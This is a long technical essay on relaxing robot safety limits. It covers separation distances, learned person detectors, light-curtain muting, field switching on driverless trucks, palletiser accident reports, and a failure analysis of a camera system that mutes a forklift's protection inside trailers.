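### What refusing costs

Refusing every relaxation also loses money and can lead to injuries. At 30 relaxations an hour and 5 cents each, the restaurant loses $1.50 an hour, or $3,000 over 2,000 hours of work a year. Someone still has to finish what the robot leaves undone, and a cook can get cut chopping carrots by hand. A cook may also reach around a slow arm to finish the job, which brings hands closer to the tool than the designer intended.

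The best evidence on defeated safeguards comes from factories. In a 2006 survey, HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. It linked roughly a quarter of machine accidents to the practice. People often defeated safeguards while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, because the safeguard got in the way of the work. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocked guards, now includes a worksheet on which designers compare each task with and without the guard. If the task is quicker or easier to see without the guard, designers should expect people to defeat it.

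Figures like these can make even a mediocre model look good. Suppose a person comes within reach of the arm three times an hour. If users have disabled the strict limit on 37% of robots, the average robot leaves a person unprotected 1.1 times an hour. A model that misses one person in 1,000 leaves someone unprotected 0.003 times an hour, about 370 times less often. On these assumptions, the model is safer than the strict limit if users disable that limit on more than 0.1% of robots.

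The comparison is probably too favourable to the model. The survey is 20 years old, covers machines rather than kitchen robots, and counts temporary defeats, so the share of time without protection was lower than 37%. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is a limit slow enough to tempt people to defeat it. A certified scanner that restores full speed in an empty area removes much of that temptation without a learned model. People can also defeat a model, for example by hanging a tea towel over the camera. The strict limit should then apply again, but a model that was not trained on images from a covered lens may classify the room as empty.

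## Moving faster when no person is detected

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot move fast while people are far enough away. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this distance, and using it mostly requires measuring reaction and braking times. Establishing that nobody is within that distance is much harder than measuring those times.

### The separation formula

The protective separation distance S is the gap at which the robot must begin to stop:

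S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. Sr is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and Ss is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion allowance, is how far a hand or other body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

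According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), the specification's default for a person's speed is 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s within half a metre, when the system doesn't measure it. The example below uses 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and steady braking, which takes 0.4 s from the robot's higher speed and 0.1 s from its lower one.

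| Term | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, person's approach | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| Sr, robot's travel before braking | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 m |
| Ss, robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.01 m |
| Total before margins | 1.56 m | 0.54 m |

The person's walking makes up most of both totals, so cutting the robot's speed to a sixth only cuts the distance to about a third. At the higher speed, the person and the robot approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 cm to the distance.

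Fixed margins can add as much to the required distance as the motion does. A laser scanner that monitors a flat plane near the floor detects legs but not an arm reaching over the plane, so designers usually allow at least 0.85 m for C. With that and 0.1 m for measurement errors, the fast robot needs 2.51 m and the slow one 1.49 m. In a kitchen with a 1.2 m aisle, anyone standing opposite the arm would be too close even to the slow robot. A statistical bound on how people move could replace the fixed speed of 1.6 m/s, which is too low for a running child and too high for a cook standing at the sink.

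### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

A person detector outputs a list of the people it has found. One clear view of an elbow is enough to show that somebody is there, but an empty list shows that nobody is there only if the system covered every place a person could be and missed no one.

| Cause of the empty list | Would a better detector help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
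| An open fridge door hides a cook | No | A camera at another angle |
| A cook is lying on the floor after a fall | Yes | A sensor that detects any object on the floor |
| A child is standing below counter height | Only if the child is in view | A lower camera |
| Steam or a tea towel covers the lens | Probably not | A check that fixed marks in the room are still visible |

Coverage and miss rate are separate quantities. Let c be the chance that a person in the room is somewhere the cameras cover, and m the chance that the detector misses a person in view. The overall chance of missing someone is then

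(1 − c) + c × m.

With 98% coverage and a miss rate of one in 1,000 for people in view, the system misses about 2.1% of people. A detector ten times better reduces this only to 2.0%, while a second camera that halves the blind area reduces it to 1.1%. Published miss rates normally cover only people in view, because someone had to see the people in the test images well enough to label them.

### A camera that sets the robot's speed

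Bricher and Müller tested speed adaptation on a KUKA arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs at the same block. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its image, fed one of four learned models. Two located the whole body and two located separate body parts. The arm could move at 1.6 m/s while the worker was far away. Near the worker, it slowed to a speed at which a collision should stay within the contact limits for the body part hit. They used collision measurements to set this speed at 50 mm/s for the head, 100 mm/s for hands and chest, and 200 mm/s for thighs.

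The task took 35.1 s at a constant slow speed, 27.0 s with a certified type of laser scanner switching the speed, and 22.8 s with either body-part model. The best learned models were about 15% faster than the scanner, but the scanner alone provided about two-thirds of the total time saved. The whole-body models took 24.8 and 25.6 s, only 5% to 8% less than with the scanner.

Much of the learned models' advantage therefore seems to come from telling body parts apart when the worker is close. Using this distinction to set the arm's speed also relaxes the safety limit. If the nearest body part is the head and a model mistakes it for a hand, the arm may move at twice the speed allowed for a head.

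The required distances in the experiment were probably too short. Bricher and Müller leave out the stopping term, since the arm is meant to slow down and keep working. They also count only 5 mm for the robot's travel during the reaction time, the distance it covers in the 3 ms needed to read its joint angles. But the whole system took up to 305 ms with the fastest model and 812 ms with the slowest to slow the arm to a safe speed. In 812 ms, an arm that starts at 1.6 m/s could cover around a metre, which is roughly its full reach. Including that travel would make the robot slow down earlier and save less time.

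The detection tests also used a single person. The model that outlined the whole body never missed the person, while the model that drew a bounding box around the body failed on up to 7% of samples when the person walked or lifted a box. Limbs were harder to detect. One body-part model missed the right upper arm in 31% of samples when the person stood 2.5 m away, and the other missed the left lower arm in 41% when the person sat 5.5 m away with arms outstretched.

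Some of these failures only waste time, as when partial occlusion sometimes made the robot slow down unnecessarily. Missing a person completely is more serious, because the arm slows when a detected body part comes too close, and an undetected person can't trigger that slowdown. At 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 32 times the speed allowed near a head and has about 1,000 times the kinetic energy.

Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study and "not a certified or deployable safety system". They list its limits as one person, one task, ten runs per method, simplified comparisons and no formal statistical testing. A safety controller passed the speed command to the arm, but this only makes delivery of the command reliable. The command itself can still be wrong if the system fails to detect a person.

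### Combining images and adding monitors

At Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, engineers want a robot arm to stop for people but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a test hall with three ceiling cameras. They deliberately collected scenes that common detectors handle badly, such as people hidden by an object or completely covered by clothing. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in the 2,520 test images, or about 25%. The miss rate would be much lower on an ordinary working day, but a robot that relaxes its limits is most dangerous in scenes like these.

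The target was PL b, which they express as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would be enough, because the chance of missing a person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million. They note that this holds only if the misses are statistically independent. Their examples, a person bending to tie a shoe and another carrying a box that hides most of the body, suggest that the misses cluster.

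The calculation also compares a probability for each group of nine images with a rate per hour. At an assumed ten images a second, there are 4,000 such groups in an hour. If someone stayed in view, the system would overlook them about once every 60 hours, even if the misses were independent. Meeting the target would require groups of 15 images. Waiting for 15 images instead of one could delay the reaction by 1.4 s, which adds 4.3 m to the separation distance for the robot moving at 1.5 m/s.

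The delay is less of a problem for speeding up than for slowing down. An arm can wait through a full minute of empty images before speeding up and lose only a little working time, but it has to slow down promptly when someone walks in. Even a long wait, though, won't reveal a cook who is behind the fridge door the whole time.

Kurzidem and colleagues therefore add other monitors. The three cameras cover one another's blind spots, and a conventional motion detector senses movement without being trained to recognise people. It could detect someone in a fire protection suit whom the learned model fails to recognise, but it would not detect someone lying still after a fall.

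The motion detector also responds to the transport vehicle. For the arm to keep running, the learned model has to attribute that movement to the vehicle, and both the detector and the model could then miss a person walking close behind it. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the project behind this work, the robot slows or stops for a person depending on the zone, much as with a laser scanner's fields, but doesn't change speed for a vehicle. The institute discussed the project with manufacturers and certification bodies in late 2025 and describes the safety of AI components as an open issue.

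### Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses, on 15 September 2026. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but this one is designed to work near people without them, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). The robot uses learned models and several kinds of sensors to monitor for people, and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Sitting makes sense because the robot could fall on someone if it stayed standing. Digit 5 is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026).

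Each of these responses adds a restriction, but the design counts as tighten-only authority only if a certified protection still keeps the robot away from a person the detector misses. With the barrier gone, Digit 5 may keep walking. Its normal motion is then the relaxed state, and it continues for as long as the system detects nobody. An interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the same dependence in a humanoid coming down an aisle, which must recognise that "I'm a human, not a stone pillar" before it powers parts down.

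Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's previous generation of robot already had an onboard safety controller, a controlled stop and a handheld control for staff. These were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so the barriers stayed. The main addition it describes for the new robot is human detection, which runs on an onboard NVIDIA computer. A safety controller can carry out a stop reliably, but it needs a signal that someone is there. Safety would depend much less on the learned detector if one of the robot's sensors were a certified presence sensor that could stop the robot on its own.

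The time the robot takes to sit down also counts as stopping time in the separation formula. If it needs 2 s to sit (an assumed figure) and 0.2 s to react, a person walking towards it covers 3.5 m before it is seated. A standing robot of that height could also fall on someone up to about 1.8 m away, so it may have to detect people more than 5 m away. In a warehouse with shelving, a person can appear at a corner much closer than that. In October, Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reported that Agility's partnership with FORT Robotics adds a stop pendant and sensing beyond the robot's own sensors. External sensors could cover the far side of a corner, but a detector that uses them can still miss people in view.

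Digit 5 appears to have no third-party certificate yet for working without barriers. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that the two companies planned to run Digit through NVIDIA's inspection lab before seeking final certification, and the launch coverage doesn't mention a certificate. An earlier Digit apparently passed an "OSHA-recognized" safety test in November 2025 (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*), but Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers. Two of the documents that Agility considers most relevant are unfinished: ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI in safety functions. Customers get early access to Digit 5 in mid-2027, with a wider release late that year.

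Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they are weak evidence about detecting people in the open. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous miss would show with 95% confidence only that such misses happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is far short of what PL d requires.

### Certified sensors that only detect objects

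The certified sensors that already let robots speed up in an empty area detect objects but don't recognise them. Laser scanners rated PL d are common in factories, and manufacturers also sell radar with that rating. In 2026, exida Ireland certified ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair that covers a half-sphere around itself. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* reports that it is rated PL d and SIL 2, a comparable grade in the general standard for electronic safety systems.

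| Sensor | What it registers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | An object in a flat plane | Heads, arms and anything else outside the plane |
| Safety radar | Movement, in some designs as slight as breathing | People behind metal |
| ADAR One | An object at any height that returns an echo | People behind other objects |
| Learned person detector | Something that resembles the people in its training data | Hidden people, and unfamiliar poses or clothing |

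The certificate for one of these sensors covers how reliably it detects a specified object within a specified area, including when a part fails. For example, assessors can test a laser scanner with a dark cylinder about as thick as a leg. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, makes a similar case for sensors that use sound, which travels at a known speed, so an echo either returns within a set time or doesn't. Sandven has a product to sell, but he is right about the worst case, because engineers can calculate the longest detection time and use it in the separation formula.

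The certificate doesn't cover whatever is behind the fridge door. Installers still have to place the sensors so that nobody can stand in a blind spot, and the integrator and the local authority give final approval for a deployment. A certified report of "clear" is therefore also a judgment that nobody is there, but it doesn't require a definition of a person. If the covered space contains no object larger than a certain size, it contains no person larger than that size, whatever they are wearing and however they are lying.

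It is much harder to certify a model's claim that an object in the danger zone is not a person. The robot keeps moving because the model has classified the object as harmless, but no test cylinder can represent every person the model might have to recognize, including a child under a blanket or a cook behind a stack of crates. Kurzidem and colleagues note that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, and give the definition of a human as their example. The same difficulty arises when a camera suspends a forklift's protection because the object ahead looks like a pallet.

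Errors in the two claims also have different consequences. The robot slows down unnecessarily if a presence sensor mistakes steam for a person, whereas it keeps going if a model mistakes a person for a trolley. Sandven recommends keeping the certified sensing separate from the AI so that an AI error can't disable it.

In a kitchen, this caution makes the robot slow down for harmless objects. A stool left beside the counter would keep the arm slow until someone moved it. A learned model could recognise the stool and let the arm speed up, but it would then also have to detect a child climbing onto it.

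## Muting and field switching in certified machines

Certified machines have long relaxed their protection when the context allows it. A palletiser, which stacks goods on pallets, has an opening where each finished pallet leaves. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening, stops the machine when anything breaks a beam. The pallet breaks the beams too, so the control system suspends the curtain while the pallet passes. This is called muting, which ISO 13849 defines as the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function, according to *Safe material flow* (2023), a guide from the sensor maker SICK.

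### A pallet passes a light curtain

ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* describes a version with four sensors, two in front of the curtain and two behind it. In the example below, a 1.2 m pallet moves at 0.2 m/s. The sensors are 40 cm and 15 cm before the curtain, and 15 cm and 40 cm after it. (The distances and speed are illustrative.)

| Time | Position of the pallet | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Front reaches sensor 1 | Two timers start, one for the first pair of sensors and one for the whole passage |
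| 1.25 s | Front reaches sensor 2 | Muting begins |
| 2.0 s | Front breaks the curtain | The machine keeps running |
| 2.75 s | Front reaches sensor 3 | A timer for the second pair starts |
| 4.0 s | Front reaches sensor 4 | All four sensors are active |
| 6.0 to 7.25 s | Rear leaves sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 3 and 4 keep the curtain muted |
| 8.0 s | Rear clears the curtain | The curtain is still muted |
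| 8.75 s | Rear leaves sensor 3 | Muting ends |

The machine's ordinary controller also has to send an enable signal indicating that a pallet is due. If the sequence starts without that signal, the machine stops.

All four sensors have to be active at the same moment, so only an object at least 80 cm long can get through. A person walking in alone would release sensor 1 before reaching sensor 4, which ABB's logic treats as a wrong sequence. It then ends the muting, stops the machine and blocks a restart until an operator clears the fault and presses reset. The same happens if the second sensor of a pair responds too late, or if the pallet takes longer than the time allowed to pass through.

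Phoenix Contact's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* shows what happens when a person blocks one muting sensor and then walks into the curtain. The machine stops because muting never began, and it stays stopped until someone resets it, even after the person steps back out.

If muting fails and a pallet is stuck in the light curtain, an operator can turn a key switch that lets the machine run to move the pallet out. This override ends automatically when the sensors are clear or its timer runs out. If the timer runs out first, the operator can reset the system and start another override. Certified systems therefore allow a limit to be overridden, but on the command of a person at the machine.

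ABB notes that muting sensors don't have to be fail-safe. They can be ordinary proximity switches, because a fault in one of them can't mute the curtain by itself. Safety engineers already let unrated components loosen a certified protection, which is an argument for giving a learned model the same role. Whether a model could fill that role depends on the conditions under which the sensors are used.

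### The conditions for muting

Most of these conditions come from two standards, IEC 61496-1 for the protective device and IEC 62046 for its use on a machine. The table combines the 2012 text of IEC 61496-1, as quoted in ABB's manual, with a 2005 draft of IEC 62046, as quoted in ABB's *Configuration and programming*.

| Condition | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | At least two hard-wired sources to start muting and two to stop it; no single fault may start it | A sensor stuck on |
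| Order and timing | A wrong sequence or conflicting signals must not mute; the draft recommends at most 4 s between the sensors of a pair | Someone setting off the sensors by chance |
| No start after a stop | Muting can't begin once the curtain has tripped | Restarting the machine with a person inside |
| Automatic end | Muting ends when the first of the signals maintaining it changes | A curtain left off after the pallet has gone |
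| Time limit | Only long enough for the material to pass | A jammed pallet |
| Fault response | The machine locks out or needs a manual restart | A fault that clears itself unnoticed |
| Indication | A status signal or indicator | People unaware that the curtain is off |

SICK's summary of the 2018 edition of IEC 62046 confirms the rules on independent signals, timing and automatic ending. It adds protection against damaged or misaligned sensors and foreseeable misuse.

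Indication is the least settled of these conditions. BGN's *Zugang zu den Schutzbereichen von Palettierern* (2014), a checklist from the German accident insurer for the food and hospitality trades, calls for a white lamp at the curtain. But IEC 62046 tells designers to consider whether a lamp could encourage people to enter, and SICK concludes that it may be better not to have one.

While the curtain is off, people need another form of protection, which at a palletiser is the pallet itself. BGN allows a gap of at most 230 mm between the pallet and the curtain's posts, and doesn't let the pallet stop in the opening, because someone could squeeze past it. The trade article *Light curtain options for high-efficiency pallet handling* lists this substitute protection as a condition for muting. It also says that muting must not depend entirely on software signals, a condition that bears directly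 on learned models.

Factories don't always comply. Albrecht von Pfeil's *Muting in practice* (2026) gives the maximum gap as 200 mm and reports that half-loaded pallets often leave much more. Muting sensors also can't detect mesh containers reliably, so some installers let the pallet underneath trigger the muting. Anyone can then switch off the curtain by placing an empty pallet in it. Von Pfeil works for Leuze, which sells alternatives, but BGN's checklist also treats the gap as a hazard.

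One alternative keeps most of the protection active. Two laser scanners cover the opening, and the safety system turns off only the part of their field that matches the measured width of the load, so a person walking beside the load still stops the machine. Leuze's version reaches PL d.

SICK's C4000 Fusion light curtain distinguishes a car body's carrier from a person without muting. The installer specifies how many objects may cross the beams, how wide they are, how far apart, and in what order. Any other pattern stops the machine. A certified device can therefore classify an object as not a person, provided a few measurements describe the permitted object. A learned camera that recognises pallets for a forklift does a similar job, but what it accepts as a pallet has no such short description.

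### Switching the field on a moving truck

Field switching changes the area a sensor monitors without suspending the monitoring. A laser scanner on a driverless truck has to monitor further ahead as the truck speeds up. The example below assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking at 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m.

| Speed band | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Length of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
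| Up to 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.05 m | 0.34 m |
| Up to 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| Up to 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.80 m |

These zones do not account for the person's own walking, which made up most of the distance for the kitchen arm. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the truck must stop before it touches a stationary person. The standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path.

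Steering adds a second input. A turning truck sweeps an area to one side, so an engineer might draw a left, a straight and a right version of each of the three zones and test all nine before the truck enters service. While the truck drives, sensors on the wheels measure its speed and another sensor measures the steering angle. The combination selects one of the nine stored zones, so the scanner never computes a new shape.

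Selecting the wrong zone can be as dangerous as having no scanner. If a truck travelling at 2 m/s used the shortest zone, it would detect a person only 34 cm ahead but travel 60 cm before it began braking, so it would hit them at full speed. The speed measurement is therefore part of the safety function. Designers typically measure speed twice and compare the results. If the two disagree, or the inputs match none of the stored cases, the truck usually stops.

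The other option is to fall back to the largest zone. The only drawback is unnecessary stops, as long as that zone encloses all the others. The longest straight zone doesn't, because it leaves out the area beside the truck that the truck sweeps through in a tight turn.

### Driving up to a load or a wall

A truck that collects a pallet has to drive right up to it, and the scanner would normally stop the truck before it got there. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, allows the truck to mute its detection of people for such manoeuvres but restricts how it does so. TÜV Rheinland reproduces the rule for areas with more than 500 mm of free space on both sides and ahead. The truck may travel there at its rated speed while detection is active at PL d, but at no more than 0.3 m/s while detection is muted. Muting also makes the area an "operating hazard zone" that needs floor markings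 or extra warnings. These figures come from the 2020 edition, which BSI's *Industrial trucks* (2023) has since replaced in Britain.

A collision can still cause harm at the low speed. A one-tonne truck at 0.3 m/s carries 45 J, ten times as much as a 4 kg arm at 1.5 m/s. But the truck takes 1.7 s to cover half a metre, which gives people time to move away, and the free space gives them somewhere to go. The standard thus replaces one protection with several others. By contrast, a kitchen robot that speeds up because a model classifies the room as empty gives up its main protection without adding another.

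The exchange also relies on a controlled workplace. ISO's *Industrial trucks*, a draft of the same standard, sets out how to prepare the operating zone and excludes trucks for public areas. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the current IEC 62046, covers industrial uses and people aged 14 and over. Neither document was written for homes with young children.

### People who got past the safeguard

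In March 2004, an operator at a Massachusetts ice cream factory died in a palletiser whose light curtain was off. According to the state investigation, the Massachusetts FACE Program's *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007), the curtain switched off when a full pallet was ready to leave and came back on only when the machine detected the next empty pallet in position. Sometimes the machine failed to detect a broken or crooked pallet, so the hoist waited and the curtain stayed off. Operators routinely walked through it to straighten the pallet.

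Nobody saw the accident, but the operator had apparently just done this when the machine detected the pallet. The hoist rose with the operator on top and crushed them against the plate above.

This machine did not meet several of the conditions for muting. The curtain stayed off even when no pallet filled the opening, the suspension had no time limit, and a detection fault prolonged it instead of ending it. The signal that switched the curtain back on also started the hoist. By then the operator was already behind the curtain, so it could not protect them. The company planned a second curtain so that one of the two would always be active, and made a pole for straightening pallets from outside.

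In other cases, people got in through a weak point in the guarding and then set off a sensor that controlled production:

- OSHA's *Employee killed when caught in palletizer* describes a forklift operator who reached through a home-made gate in 1990 to pull a pallet into place. This tripped the electric eye that signals the lift to rise.
- At an Australian fertiliser factory, a gap in the perimeter fence let people in without activating any safety device. A worker inside the fence activated a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped and killed them, as WorkSafe WA's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) reports.
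- HSE Network (2026) reports on a supervisor in Scotland who found an interlocked gate hard to open and went in through a loose panel to clear a blockage. A sensor on the conveyor restarted the machine. The supervisor survived with multiple fractures and two collapsed lungs, and the company pleaded guilty to safety failings in August 2026.

In all three cases, the sensors correctly detected that something was there, but the control logic treated it as product. A learned model that recognised people might have prevented these accidents by keeping the machine stopped, a use that only adds protection.

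Investigators write such reports only after someone is hurt, so the reports can't show how often muting or interlocks fail. They do show that people often enter machines to clear jams. Jams can be routine. At a bottling plant where an operator died in 2000, workers said they might deal with fallen or misaligned bottles nine or ten times a shift (Washington FACE Program, *Temporary Worker Killed when Caught in Machinery at a Bottling Plant*, 2004). In a kitchen, a cook might similarly reach in to free a piece of carrot stuck to the blade. The scene would still look like chopping, so a model that judged only the task would keep the limit relaxed.

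### Testing a scene judgment against the same features

Five features made muting and field switching certifiable: a short list of states, simple measurable triggers, independent signals, a bounded duration and a safe default. The accident in Massachusetts suggests adding a sixth, some other protection while the usual one is off. The table checks a model that outputs "this is a chopping task and nobody is near" against all six.

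| Feature | Pallet at a light curtain | Chopping with nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of states | Muted or active | Achievable, with one setting for chopping and one for everything else |
| Measurable trigger | Four sensors blocked in order | Achievable for the task, but not for the absence of people |
| Independent signals | Separate sensors | Only if the second signal doesn't come from the same images |
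| Bounded duration | Ends with the pallet or the timer | Achievable, if the model can't simply renew it |
| Safe default | A missing or odd signal stops the machine | Works for a lost signal, but not for a wrong "clear" |
| Other protection | The pallet fills the opening | None, unless a guard keeps hands from the blade |

One half of the judgment, "this is a chopping task", can be replaced by physical measurements. A switch in the knife's holder can detect that the robot has taken the knife, and another can detect that a clamp is holding the food. An assessor can test both switches in an afternoon, but using them leaves the model little to decide about the task.

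Only a rated presence sensor can confirm that nobody is near. A second signal doesn't help unless it can also distinguish a person from whatever is allowed through. SICK sells a certified system in which the process controller provides the first muting signal and an interruption of the light curtain provides the second. This works because the controller tracks when a pallet is due. If a learned model provided the first signal and misclassified a person as a pallet, the person could trigger the second by walking into the curtain.

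A time limit is easy to add but may achieve little if the model can renew the permission at once. If a kitchen robot's permission lasted ten seconds and the model kept renewing it, a cook the model had overlooked could be unprotected for minutes. ABB's logic can't start a new muting cycle until the sensors are clear, so a pallet has to leave before the next one can mute the curtain. Requiring the robot to put the knife back in its holder before each renewal would be closer to ABB's rule, but it would slow the work.

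The model differs most from a wheel sensor in whether the safety controller can detect a fault and switch to the safe default. The controller can detect a wheel sensor fault when two speed readings disagree, or when a truck appears to jump from 0.3 to 2 m/s in a hundredth of a second. A false "clear" from the model gives the controller no such sign.

A new standard may make the claim easier to specify. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of IEC 62998-1 on sensors that protect people, includes minimum decision probabilities and confidence information that a sensor passes on with its result. It also has an annex on children's body sizes and extends to service robots. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026. A developer could use it to state which people a model must detect, under what conditions and how reliably, but would still have to produce evidence that the model does so.

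A learned model could supply the enable signal in existing muting logic without such evidence, because that signal already comes from an ordinary controller and can't mute anything without the sensors. In a kitchen, the model could withhold the signal whenever it detected a person or didn't recognise the task. If it wrongly reported that the area was clear, the limit still wouldn't change unless the rated sensors also allowed it.

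## A learned camera system that mutes a forklift's safety functions

In the main example of the chipmaker NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint (2026), cameras around a loading dock watch for people, and software mutes an autonomous forklift's onboard protection while the forklift is inside a trailer. The system checks every condition for muting with learned perception, and no safety-rated sensor has to confirm the result.

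The design addresses a common warehouse problem. According to NVIDIA, a forklift inside a trailer has little room to manoeuvre, and its own sensors wrongly register cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. A certified scanner can't solve this alone because it detects only that something is close, and inside a trailer the walls and cargo are always close.

Wrongly muting the safety functions there could easily kill someone. A three-tonne truck at 1.5 m/s (illustrative figures) has about 3,400 J of kinetic energy, and it blocks the only way out for anyone at the far end. ISO 13849-1 requires PL d for an irreversible injury that people can't avoid, or PL e if they are in the danger zone often or for long.

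### From camera image to mute command

A learned detector finds people and forklifts in the video, and a tracker follows each one from frame to frame. The software compares their positions with a restricted area in front of the trailer and a line, called a tripwire, across the trailer's entrance. It then reports events, such as "person entered the trailer" or "restricted area clear".

A separate monitor checks whether the images are usable. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, it first records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. It later flags images outside those ranges, which can reveal a covered or fogged lens or a lighting fault. It also flags lost and corrupted video. Each camera counts as untrusted until it has delivered a run of healthy images.

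The next step, event fusion, merges reports of the same event from different cameras. In the settings that NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* lists, two reports merge if their similarity is at least 0.4:

similarity = 0.4 × time + 0.4 × position + 0.2 × attributes

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The time score falls quickly, to about 0.01 if two cameras register a crossing 30 ms apart, assuming the usual Gaussian formula. At that gap, the reports merge only if the positions score about 0.5 or more, even when the attributes match perfectly. Fusion also marks any event more than one second old as stale.

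The decision logic can run on a "safety island", a processor with its own power and clock that is isolated from the main computer. Under the reference rule in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the software sends "mute" if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people inside is zero and the restricted area is clear. Otherwise it sends "unmute". The count goes up by one when a person crosses the tripwire into the trailer and down by one when a person crosses back.

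The integrator, the company that installs the system, decides what the truck does with the command. NVIDIA's *SIL Overview* says the blueprint raises an alarm or signals all clear but "does not stop the vehicle". If "mute" switches off the truck's person detection, the learned model overrides a certified protection. If it only permits a higher speed while that detection stays active, the model relaxes a limit, and how far it can safely do so depends on what the remaining protection can do at the higher speed.

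### A missed entry stays in the count

The failures below come from an analysis of the published reference logic. In *Deploy the Safety Core*, NVIDIA says it expects integrators to extend or adapt that logic, so a finished system may handle these failures better.

Suppose a worker follows the truck into the trailer and the software misses the crossing.

| Event | Truck in trailer | People counted inside | Restricted area | Command |
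|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck drives in | Yes | 0 | Clear | Mute |
| A worker walks up to the trailer | Yes | 0 | Occupied | Unmute |
| The worker steps inside, and the software misses the crossing | Yes | 0 (should be 1) | Clear | Mute |

The restricted area protects the worker on the way in, but it becomes clear once the worker steps into the trailer. The system then relies only on the count, which is wrong, so it mutes the safety functions just after the worker has entered a confined space with the forklift.

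An ordinary person detector often corrects a miss in the next image, but a counter that misses someone crossing for half a second stays wrong for as long as that person is inside. Suppose the software detects 99.9% of crossings and people enter a trailer behind the truck 20 times in a 16-hour day. It then misses one entry every 50 days at a single dock, or about one every 30 hours across 40 docks. The rate at each dock is more than a thousand times the failure rate that PL d allows.

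The count can also be wrong when people leave. When one of two workers leaves the trailer, two cameras may each report the exit. If fusion fails to merge the reports, the count drops from two to zero with one worker still inside. Integrators should check that the count can't fall below zero. If it could, someone who entered unnoticed but was counted leaving would take it from zero to −1, and the next person to enter would bring it back to zero, allowing muting with that person inside.

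A missed exit is safer because the count stays too high and the truck stays slow. But staff would then want to clear the count, and restarting the software presumably sets it to zero whether or not the trailer is empty.

NVIDIA has recorded a similar fault in its own simulated tests. *Interpreting the Report* describes "counter-drift", a known issue on long runs in which the system reports "muted" in a test where it should never have muted. The failures coincide with the periods when the forklift is in the trailer. NVIDIA plans a fix and meanwhile advises testers to restart the software between runs. Restarting is reasonable in a simulation, but in a warehouse the drift could appear mid-shift with people around.

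Detecting people in the trailer directly would be better than inferring their presence from a count at the door. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, the cameras monitor the trailer's interior, but the reference rule has no input for a person detected there. An integrator could make the interior a second restricted area, but the cameras may not have a good view of it. NVIDIA warns testers that the detector can lose even the forklift deep inside the trailer, usually because something blocks the camera's view, and a person is much easier to hide than a forklift.

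### How the simulated tests score the decision

NVIDIA's test tool compares the system's mute decisions with the true positions of people and trucks in a simulated warehouse. NVIDIA's guidance considers a run healthy if the system is unmuted in at least 95% of the images in which it should be, so a healthy run could leave the protection muted for three minutes of every hour that it should be on. The guidance also allows a delay of up to one second before unmuting, and it is met if the system detects 95% of people's entries into the restricted area within three seconds.

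NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios* shows a restricted area that extends 4.7 m from the trailer entrance. Someone walking straight in at 1.6 m/s crosses it in 2.9 s. If the truck's protection comes back on after one second, the person still has about 3 m to walk before reaching the trailer. If the software fails to detect the person for three seconds, they are already inside. Someone who comes in from the side may have less distance to cover.

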